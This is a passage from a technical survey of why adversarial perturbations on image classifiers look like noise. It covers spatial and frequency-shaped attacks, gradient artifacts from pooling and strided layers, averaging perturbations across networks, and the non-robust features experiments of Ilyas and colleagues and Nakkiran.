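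The attack still relies on the input gradient, g. By the chain rule, the loss changes with a pixel's shift Δu at a rate of g · ∂x/∂u, which is the gradient multiplied by how quickly the photograph's pixel values change at that point. To keep the warp smooth, Xiao and colleagues penalise differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels.

The attacks made three handwritten-digit networks give chosen wrong labels to at least 99.95% of images. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.56% for a ResNet-32 and 98.84% for a larger network. The altered images seldom showed any noise pattern. In a test with images altered to fool Inception v3, 93 people saw each altered image next to its original for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered image 47% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

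Shifting a whole picture by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance without visibly changing the picture, so Xiao and colleagues limited the warp rather than the pixel changes. Their attack therefore can't be compared with ordinary ones at equal budget. Their penalty also imposes smoothness on the warp, though perhaps incompletely. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the penalty's weight, this kind of attack tends to rearrange pixels locally within certain regions rather than bend the object's overall shape. The directions in which the pixels move may therefore show some of the disorder seen in ordinary perturbations.

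Other spatial attacks leave less room for noise. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) built up small deformations by gradient descent and demonstrated them on handwritten digits and on two ImageNet networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-101. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) only rotated and shifted the whole image, yet still fooled state-of-the-art classifiers. An angle and two distances fully describe such a change, so it cannot contain pixel-level noise. Gradient methods could not reliably find the most damaging rotations and shifts, although they usually can find the most damaging perturbations within an L-infinity or L2 limit.

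### Building images in other coordinates

*Feature Visualization* uses the input gradient to generate images from random noise, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. When Olah and colleagues took plain gradient steps in pixel values, the images stayed noisy even with a carefully tuned step size. After a long run, some of what the targeted part of the network detects also appeared, but fine patterns still dominated.

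Olah and colleagues rescale the frequency coordinates, which slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't remove them as a filter would, so they can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. They also describe stronger measures, such as shifting or rotating the image at random before each step. Other researchers have guided the search with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. The strongest measures give the most realistic pictures but make it hardest to tell which parts came from the classifier.

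*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the strength of every wave to match natural images and lets the search change only the waves' positions. The spectrum therefore contains no information about the network, and any recognisable content must come from how the waves line up, which the gradients determine. The method produced interpretable pictures for large, modern networks and for every ImageNet label.

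Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, search at several resolutions at once. They used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and have no training in producing images. The search looks for an image that matches a given caption, and it builds this image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ))

where each Pᵣ is a small picture of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224. The sizes range from a single pixel to the full resolution, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range.

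Every step updates all the small pictures together. One pixel in the 7 by 7 picture controls a block of roughly 32 by 32 pixels in the final image, so its gradient is approximately the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients. These add up to a large step if they share a sign, but nearly cancel if their signs alternate from pixel to pixel. Broad shapes therefore grow quickly, while fine grain can grow only through the highest-resolution pictures.

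After 100 steps, the method produced recognisable volcanoes, city views and national flags, and their power fell off with frequency roughly as it does in photographs. Searching directly over the pixels with the same aim produced noise-like patterns. Both kinds of image match the caption by CLIP's measure, so the search procedure strongly affects which kind appears.

Besides changing the coordinates, Fort and Whitaker averaged gradients at each step over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels. They used three CLIP models together, although one was enough. Without the multiple resolutions, the shifts, noise and extra models gave the image some structure but no coherent scene. The resolutions were not sufficient without the shifts and noise either. Shifts and noise change the search's objective because the image must match the caption in every shifted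 and noisy copy, so a fine pattern that works only at exact pixel positions no longer scores well. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method avoids noise-like solutions, and that some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no obvious reason.

This method also doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. When Fort and Whitaker started from a photograph, the search added snow or a volcano, which are large changes. The experiment shows that a standardly trained network's gradients contain enough information to draw a recognisable scene. It leaves open whether a change of 8/255 could carry a recognisable picture as efficiently as noise.

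Another approach is to build several resolutions into the network rather than the search. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), simple gradient steps against such a network turned an image of an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and making it spikier. However, the network was trained further after being adapted to use several resolutions, so the experiment changed both the path of the gradients and what the network had learned.

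### Matching the perturbation to the image

Filters and multiple resolutions favour broad patterns in every photograph. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott et al., 2019) penalises changes to the activations of the network's deeper layers as well as changes to the pixels. The resulting perturbations concentrate on objects and leave much of the background alone. The penalty doesn't explicitly favour smoothness, which makes this structure harder to attribute to the attacker's design. But the penalty does change the problem, because this attack must change the label while disturbing the deeper layers as little as possible, whereas an ordinary attack can disturb them by any amount.

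Other methods match the structure of the perturbation to the photograph. The perturbations in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* are smooth only where the photograph is smooth, so they may be noisy over textured areas and sharp across edges. They are virtually invisible even when magnified. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes a related method, input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation (IFAP), which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the network's gradients and then reshapes the perturbation's spectrum to follow the image's. A photograph of open sky should therefore give mostly broad shading, and a close-up of woven cloth should give more fine detail.

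Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on house numbers, everyday objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. The altered images resembled the originals more closely in structure and texture than images from earlier attacks did, and they fooled a wide range of architectures. The perturbations also survived blurring and JPEG compression better. The university's account gives no success rates or perturbation budgets, so it is unclear whether the natural look weakens the attack. One of their measures is how similar the perturbation's spectrum is to the image's. The method imposes this similarity directly, so a high score mainly confirms that the reshaping worked.

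In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) define the set of allowed perturbations through a family of frequency transforms and search for the best attack within that set, rather than computing an ordinary perturbation and reshaping it afterwards. Their attacks also worked on architectures not used in the search. Patterns that work so widely must exploit weaknesses that many networks share, but their form still depends on which perturbations the attacker chose to allow.

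## Noise added by backpropagation through the network

The input gradient looks noisy before an attack turns it into a perturbation. To explain a classifier's decision, researchers often draw the gradient as a map, shading each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) compared these maps with maps from slower methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, and found that the gradient maps had more power at high frequencies. Part of this excess arises in the layers that shrink a network's feature maps.

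### How each layer passes the gradient back

A convolutional network usually halves the width and height of its feature maps several times. Max pooling does this by keeping the largest value in each 2 by 2 window, and average pooling does it by taking the mean of the four values. A strided convolution does it by applying its filter only at every second position in each direction.

During backpropagation, a pooling layer distributes the gradient at each output among the inputs to that output. With four inputs, average pooling gives each one a quarter of the gradient, because changing one number changes the mean by a quarter as much. Max pooling gives the whole gradient to the largest input and nothing to the other three, because the maximum changes only with the largest number.

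In a convolution, an input receives the gradient of every output that used it, multiplied by the weight that connects them. Take a single row of inputs, a filter with weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, a stride of 2, and output gradients hᵢ. The inputs receive

input 2i: w₀hᵢ + w₂hᵢ₋₁

input 2i + 1: w₁hᵢ

Every second input gets two contributions and the rest get one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some inputs get four contributions and others only one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that this happens whenever the stride does not divide the filter's width evenly. The extreme case is a filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters, which pass gradient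 to only a quarter of their inputs.

The table shows this for a 4 by 4 map with a gradient of 1 at every output. The filters that are 1 and 3 pixels wide have all weights equal to 1, and the 3 by 3 pattern is the one found away from the edges of a larger map. The 2 by 2 filter, an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), has three weights of 1 and one of −1.

| Input values | Average pooling | Max pooling | 1 by 1 filter, stride 2 | 2 by 2 filter, stride 2 | 3 by 3 filter, stride 2 |
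|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 7 2 4 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 2 4 2 |
| 1 5 8 6 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 −1 1 −1 | 2 1 2 1 |
| 4 2 3 9 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 2 4 2 |
| 6 5 1 7 | ¼ ¼ ¼ ¼ | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 −1 1 −1 | 2 1 2 1 |

The gradient was uniform when it reached each layer, so the layer produced all the variation in the table. Average pooling adds none. The strided filters produce a checkerboard-like pattern that repeats every two pixels. The 2 by 2 filter does so even though it covers every input exactly once, because its weights differ. A network could learn weights that give every input the same total, such as w₀ + w₂ = w₁ in the one-dimensional case. Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks, which use the same arithmetic in the forward pass, have difficulty learning such weights.

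The Fourier transform shows how much grain this adds. With the 1 by 1 filter, a quarter of the gradient's power stays at zero frequency, and three quarters moves to the highest horizontal, vertical and diagonal frequencies. Max pooling also leaves a quarter at zero frequency, but the positions of its largest values depend on the image. If they are random, the other three quarters of the power spreads over the spectrum in proportion to

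1 − cos²(πu/N) · cos²(πv/N)

for u cycles across and v cycles down a map N pixels wide. This is zero at the lowest frequencies and rises towards the highest, so max pooling turns an even gradient into something like static with extra grain. Odena and colleagues saw both textures in pictures made by following a network's gradients. Some of the artifacts were regular checkerboards, and others were a less organised high-frequency pattern that they attribute to max pooling.

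The effects build up over several layers. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, so its layers can leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The convolutions with a stride of 1 between them can blur these patterns, but Odena and colleagues note that some remain.

### Measurements in trained and untrained networks

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet-50 and, at each layer, fitted a straight line to its amplitude against frequency. A slope near zero means a lot of high-frequency power, which appears as fine grain. The slope jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks and stayed roughly stable within each block. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high-frequency power. Some remained, perhaps because of striding elsewhere in the network.

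An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed a similar pattern of jumps, so the training data cannot be the cause.

The results for VGG-16 were similar. Max pooling added less grain with a stride of one than with a stride of two, and increasing the stride to four made little further difference. The trained network's convolutions smoothed the gradient somewhat between pooling layers.

These experiments show that max pooling adds grain, but not that it produces most of the grain in the input gradient. An untrained network's filters are random, and random filters in the first layer also add fine detail to the gradient.

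Herdt and colleagues compared two untrained versions of ResNet-34, one with the usual strided layers and one that shrank its feature maps by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values. For each version, they started with a nearly blank image and adjusted it by gradient descent until an early layer responded to it as it did to a real photograph. The reconstruction from the strided version was noisier.

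They also reconstructed animal photographs from the activations of a trained ResNet-50, then measured how closely other networks' activations on the reconstructions matched those on the originals. For the earliest layer tested, plain gradient descent scored 0.974 on ResNet-34, compared with 0.954 for a method that used a separate image generator. On VGG-19, which has no strided convolutions, the generator method scored higher, with 0.801 compared with 0.722 for gradient descent. This fits the idea that strided layers leave grainy noise that affects other networks less if they have the same kind of layers.

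Finished perturbations can contain such patterns too. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, attacked two networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They averaged the spectra of perturbations for 2,975 images and found a grid of strong frequencies, which indicates a texture that repeats at fixed intervals. The grid depended on the network's architecture but was largely the same for different images and types of attack. Raising the L-infinity budget from 5 to 20, or the number of iterations from 10 to 50, changed only the grid's strength. The attack procedure is therefore an unlikely source of this texture. The two networks also differed in their trained weights, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

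Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, revealed a similar texture in a single ResNet-50. They made 1,000 copies of a photograph, added different Gaussian noise to each, attacked every copy and summed the perturbations. The sum showed a faint checkerboard, and stronger noise made it clearer and changed its spacing. Summing cancels the parts of the perturbations that vary between copies, which should include much of the irregular grain from max pooling, but preserves a grid tied to fixed positions.

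The effects of backpropagation and learning can't be fully separated, because training uses the same backward pass. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that the uneven gradients also affect the updates to a network's filters. Some of the pattern could therefore end up in the trained weights.

### Whether uneven gradients make attacks easier

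Odena and colleagues suggested in 2016 that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse. If the output depends much more on a few pixels than on their neighbours, small changes to those pixels could have outsized effects. They said they had not investigated this.

The 4 by 4 example suggests that whether an uneven gradient helps the attack depends on the norm. The absolute values of the gradient sum to 4 under both average pooling and max pooling, so an L-infinity attack gains 4ε either way. The gradient's L2 length is 1 under average pooling and 2 under max pooling, so an L2 attack gains twice as much under max pooling, where the gradient is uneven. In a real network, the filters between the pooling layer and the image mix these values, so the difference could be larger or smaller.

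An experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with three layers that halved the resolution. Twenty networks used average pooling in these layers, 20 used max pooling and 20 used striding. All reached nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, but those with average pooling were more robust to attack.

However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradients rather than their evenness. In their theory of networks with random weights, each 2 by 2 average-pooling layer halves the length of the input gradient, so three layers reduce it to an eighth. The trained networks gained less robustness than the theory predicts, and their gradients were about ten times as large as before training. Average pooling makes gradients both smaller and more even, so the experiment can't separate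 the two effects. Odena and colleagues' conjecture appears not to have been tested directly, by varying the evenness while keeping the overall size fixed.

### Gradients that change between nearby inputs

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) describes another kind of irregularity. Most of these networks use rectifiers, units that pass on a positive input unchanged but output zero and block the gradient when the input is negative. A small change to the image can switch some of these units on or off, which makes the gradient jump.

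Balduzzi and colleagues first studied untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The gradients for different inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper, because the inputs share a smaller fraction of their active paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so half of one input's active units are also active for the other. Over L layers, only 1 in 2ᴸ of the active paths is shared. Balduzzi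 and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two gradients also falls to 1/2ᴸ, which is about 1 in 17 million at 24 layers.

Nearby inputs share more active units than this, but depth still magnifies small differences. By the same calculation, the correlation after 50 layers is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, if 99% of the active units in each layer stay on, but only about 0.005 if 90% do.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow the decay. With these connections and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. One version of a 100-layer network keeps a correlation of about 0.7. Experiments on untrained convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same difference between networks with and without skip connections. The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

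Shattered gradients do not by themselves explain why a perturbation varies so finely from pixel to pixel. Shattering describes how the gradient changes from one input to another, and a gradient could change completely between two photographs and still be smooth across each of them. Shattering does suggest that much of a perturbation's detail is specific to one exact image and would cancel in an average over slightly different images.

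### Averaging many perturbations

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged 2,700 perturbations for each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. They made ten noisy copies of each photograph and attacked every copy on 270 networks of many architectures. They used three gradient-based attacks: repeated sign steps without a random start, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels.

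A perturbation from a single ResNet-50 looked like noise, while the average across 270 networks showed the outline of the object in the photograph, such as a shark. The outline appeared as a negative, so adding the perturbation reduced the contrast of the object's features. Menn and colleagues reversed the negative in the averaged sign-step perturbations, raised the contrast, and asked people to choose among the 20 classes. People chose the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, correctly classified 56% of these perturbations but only 5.5% of those from the single network.

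With clipping, a white pixel can only get darker, which could have created such a resemblance. Menn and colleagues therefore did not clip pixel values. When they averaged over the 270 networks without adding noise to the photographs, the shapes still appeared, but less clearly.

When the attack targeted a particular wrong label, the average sometimes contained features of the target class. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes because networks differ too much in how they would turn a car into a snake, for example, so the features cancel in the average.

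Attacks that search without gradients gave similar results. For Square Attack, Menn and colleagues replaced the starting stripes with a blank perturbation, so that the stripes could not affect the result, and averaged about 27,000 perturbations per image for 40 images. They also tested an attack that changes only three pixels at a time, on ten images. Outlines of the objects emerged in both cases. These attacks never run the backward pass, but the outline was still not visible in a single perturbation. Their random proposals add noise too, so backpropagation is only one possible source of the noise that averaging removes.

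Averaging perturbations over many networks can reveal a clear outline even when each perturbation is nearly all noise. Suppose that a shape common to all networks accounts for 1% of each perturbation's power, and the rest is independent from network to network. Averaging over 270 networks leaves the shape unchanged and divides the power of the rest by 270. The shape then makes up 1/(1 + 99/270), or 73%, of the average's power.

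The common part is still a powerful attack. Menn and colleagues split the averaged perturbations along the objects' outlines and set every pixel value in each part to plus or minus 0.02. The parts inside the outlines reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 32.2–37.0%. The parts outside, which covered a larger area, reduced it only to 60.6–69.0%.

Structure can also emerge from one network if the attacker uses many images. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation to make a network label any ostrich picture as a German shepherd. Such perturbations contain regular geometric patterns that are much harder to see in a perturbation for one image. Akhtar and colleagues argue that a perturbation for one image mainly reflects that image, while one that works for a whole class has to reflect the network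 more generally.

### Whether a correct gradient can contain noise

The backward pass computes the gradient correctly in all of these cases. If max pooling gives one pixel the whole gradient and its neighbours none, then a tiny change to that pixel affects the output, while tiny changes to its neighbours have no effect. An attacker who follows the gradient is therefore using the network's true sensitivity. Part of the gradient can still be called noise, but only when considering larger changes than the gradient describes, or more than one network.

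The top-left window in the 4 by 4 example holds the values 3, 7, 1 and 5. According to the gradient, lowering the 7 by 3 should lower the output by 3, but the output falls by only 2 because 5 becomes the largest value. Raising the 5 by 3 raises the output by 1, although its gradient is zero. The gradient is exact for tiny changes but misleading for changes large enough to alter which value is largest. The grid from a 1 by 1 strided filter remains even for large changes, because a skipped input doesn't affect the layer's output however much it changes. That grid is an artifact only in the sense that it comes from the layout of the layers rather than from the photograph or the training data.

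Muzellec and colleagues tested how much the gradient's high frequencies matter for image changes of finite size. They used the linear approximation to predict the network's output for an altered image, first with the full gradient and then with its high frequencies removed. Even with only the lowest frequencies left, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Shuffled gradients, random noise and a gradient of zero gave clearly worse predictions. On two other architectures, the errors for shuffled and zero gradients were about ten times those for the most heavily filtered gradient. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be considered noise.

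This conclusion is too strong for adversarial attacks. Under the linear approximation, the high-frequency part of the gradient, g_H, contributes g_H · δ to the output's response to a change δ. This term is zero for a smooth change, however large g_H is, but an attacker can make it as large as possible by choosing a change that follows g_H. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations were longer, which shows that fine detail helps the attack. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering gradients during training might make networks more robust, but they did not test this.

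Comparing one network with many leads to a similar conclusion. Menn and colleagues set every pixel value in their perturbations to plus or minus 0.02 so that all the perturbations had the same size. The table shows accuracy under the sign-step attack.

| Perturbation | ResNet-50 | Average of three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Random signs | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| From ResNet-50 alone | 0.0% | 63.3% |
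| Average over 270 networks | 13.0% | 13.2% |

The noisy perturbation from ResNet-50 is the strongest attack on ResNet-50 itself but a weak one on the other networks. Much of what averaging removes therefore acts as noise on the other networks, but ResNet-50 is sensitive to part of it.

The layout of the layers cannot explain all of this network-specific noise. For handwritten digits, Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights. Another network with the same architecture recognised the digit in 18% of the single sign-step perturbations and 57% of the averaged ones. Averaging would not remove a grid fixed by the layout, because the grid would be in the same place in all 100 networks. The noise that cancelled must therefore have depended on the weights or on the random noise added to the copies.

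## Useful patterns that look like noise to people

A linear classifier, such as the logistic regression for handwritten 3s and 7s, has one weight per input value. The input gradient of its score is the list of weights, whatever the image. No pooling layers add grain to this gradient, and an attacker with an L2 budget doesn't need to search for the best perturbation. For simple data, a formula gives the most accurate weights directly, which also rules out accidents of training. If the perturbation still looks like noise, the reason must be in the data.

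### The best weights for two directions

Suppose there are two equally common classes of images, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread around a different mean. Write Δ for the difference between the class means and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. The most accurate classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

If the values vary independently, each weight is the difference of means divided by the variance. The table shows this calculation for one low-frequency and one high-frequency direction.

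| Direction | Variance | Difference of means | Weight | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 54.0% |
| High frequency | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 69.1% |

The classes differ 20 times as much at the low frequency as at the high one, but images of the same class also vary there, with a standard deviation of 10. At the high frequency the standard deviation is only 0.1, the same as the difference between the classes. The best classifier therefore gives the high frequency 500 times as much weight. Using both frequencies, it is right 69.5% of the time.

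The boundary between the labels lies halfway between the two means. An image at either mean is 1 from the midpoint in the low-frequency direction and 0.05 in the high-frequency direction, so its score differs from the score at the boundary by 0.02 × 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.52. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.052, which is 0.52 divided by the length of w (almost exactly 10). Nearly all of it is high-frequency, and it changes the low-frequency value by only 0.0001. An attacker who could change only the low frequency would need a perturbation of length 26.

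This classifier has no defect. The perturbation moves the image towards the other class along a direction that separates the classes, but a person who notices only broad shading would see meaningless grain. A classifier that used only the low frequency would be harder to fool, since the shortest perturbation that fooled it would have length 1. However, its accuracy would fall to 54%.

Real photographs also vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones, but their class means may differ less there too. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, checked this for the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary. The high-frequency directions were more vulnerable to L2 attacks, as in the example, but less useful for telling trucks from frogs, and no single direction was both vulnerable and very useful.

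However, many weak directions can add up to a strong one. Suppose the single high-frequency direction is replaced by 100, each with a variance of 0.01 and a difference of means of 0.01. Each direction alone gives 52% accuracy, which is worse than the low-frequency direction, but together they give 69.1%. The shortest perturbation again has length 0.052, now spread over 100 fine waves. Goh similarly built a useful but fragile feature from the CIFAR-10 directions. A sum of 100 fine waves will usually look like static unless the waves line up, even though the difference between the classes determines each wave's strength and sign.

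### Filters and signals

Fine-grained weights can also detect a smooth, visible signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use brain recordings to explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a signal's activation pattern, or how strongly it appears in each channel of the recording, from the extraction filter, the weights that recover it.

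In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second sensor gets as much weight as the first even though it doesn't record the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the class as to the channel that has it. This raises the correlation between the score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

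A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else that varies. In photographs, much of what varies is broad shading, which neighbouring pixels share. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and that one class is brighter by 1 at the first pixel and by 0.8 at the second. The best weights are proportional to

(1 − 0.95 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.95 × 1) = (0.24, −0.15)

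Images in this class are brighter at both pixels, but the filter subtracts the second pixel to cancel the shared shading. An attack that pushes an image towards this class therefore brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The perturbation changes sign from one pixel to the next, as static does, even though the class signal has the same sign at both.

Haufe and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. They extracted five rhythms from a recording with 59 scalp electrodes. All five filters had fine-grained spatial structure, while the activation patterns were much smoother. A single electrical source in the brain fit each pattern very closely, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but fit the filters poorly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56 at best.

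Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix converts it back into an activation pattern, up to scale. In the two-direction example, this turns the weights (0.02, 10) back into the difference of means (2, 0.1), which is mostly low-frequency. An input gradient corresponds to the filter, so a classifier with a noisy gradient may still be detecting something a person could see. Haufe and colleagues say that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret, but the exact conversion works only for linear ones.

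Results for such simple data do not always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a linear classifier that reaches perfect accuracy on ordinary data after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, even though the attack effectively mislabels almost all the training data. This doesn't happen with CIFAR-10. We therefore need experiments to find out whether real networks use useful patterns that look like noise.

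### Training on perturbed images with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can reduce its average to zero or below.

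For a single direction in the linear example, the average under attack is (m − ε)/s, where m is half the difference of means, ε is the L2 budget, and s is the feature's overall standard deviation. The low-frequency feature stays useful up to a budget of 1, and the high-frequency feature only up to 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed linear classifiers of this kind and proved that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in every direction.

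Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain non-robust features that networks can learn from:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list.
3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network gives it the new label. The L2 budget is 0.5, or about two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel value.
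4. Store the perturbed image with the new label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
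|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the harder test. It labels every picture of a bird "cat" and every picture of a cat "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would label cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. Instead, the new network labeled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the shifted label. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed images. On a separately collected set of test images, it got 44% right.

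When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network assigned the true label to 5.8% of images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The result therefore depends on computing the perturbations from a network that uses non-robust features.

One objection is that the new network might just be copying the first network's behaviour. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that it can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They accept that it copies features, but argue that these features must predict labels on ordinary images, because otherwise the new network would not do well on those images.

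The experiment shows that the perturbations contain useful patterns, but it doesn't show that most of each perturbation is useful. A model can learn from a weak pattern that recurs in thousands of training images, because the irregular parts differ between images and tend to cancel during training. People might even recognise the useful part if they saw it on its own. Menn and colleagues found visible outlines by averaging perturbations, and they suggest that these hidden shapes partly explain the relabelling result.

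The experiment also doesn't show that the useful patterns are fine-grained. In the same published discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify from the high-frequency part of images alone. The frequencies a network uses also depend on its architecture, since convolution favours some over others.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training data. They altered random training images until an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations for each one matched those for a second image, then gave each altered image the second image's label. A network with standard training on these images got 85.4% of ordinary test images right, and 48.2% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25. Standard training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attack. Changing the data can therefore remove much of a network's vulnerability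 to small perturbations without any change to the layers or the backward pass.

### Traces of robust features

Faint traces of visible features could also explain part of the relabelling result. An attack with a small budget can make every image slightly more like its new label, even though it can't turn a dog into a cat. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attack can shift by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature rises to −0.9. The average is 0.1, compared with −0.1 for images labelled "dog", so a new network can learn the correct association from this small difference. With fixed labels, every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, so the association is reversed.

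In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only the ten features of a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10 (one for each class). With random labels, the classifier got 23.5% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. (The CIFAR-10 accuracy to compare this with is 63.3%. Goh uses 88%, which is the ImageNet figure.) With fixed labels, it got 6.81% right, so there was no sign of leakage.

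The 23.5% is a lower limit, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear model can. Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that the fixed-label result is the stronger evidence for non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed that version with leakage in mind.

Goh's work with linear features raised a problem with the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets the definition, although the fragile part has nothing to do with the classes. A network that relied on such a mixture would be easy to fool with meaningless noise. But an attack on it would change only the useless part, and a new network trained on the relabelled images would associate the useful part with the wrong label. The fixed-label result therefore can't come from such mixtures alone.

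### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that work without any useful pattern. The idea was that separately trained networks should share the useful features but not each other's accidental flaws. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. At each step, the attack lowers the sum

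L(target network, new label) + average of L(other networks, true label)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right label. Changing a feature the networks share would raise the second term, so the attack has to rely on features or flaws specific to the target.

Nakkiran compared this attack with ordinary PGD and then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both. The last two columns of the table show how often a network trained on the perturbed images gave ordinary test images their true label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

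| Budget | Attack | Fools the target | Fools a newly trained network | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
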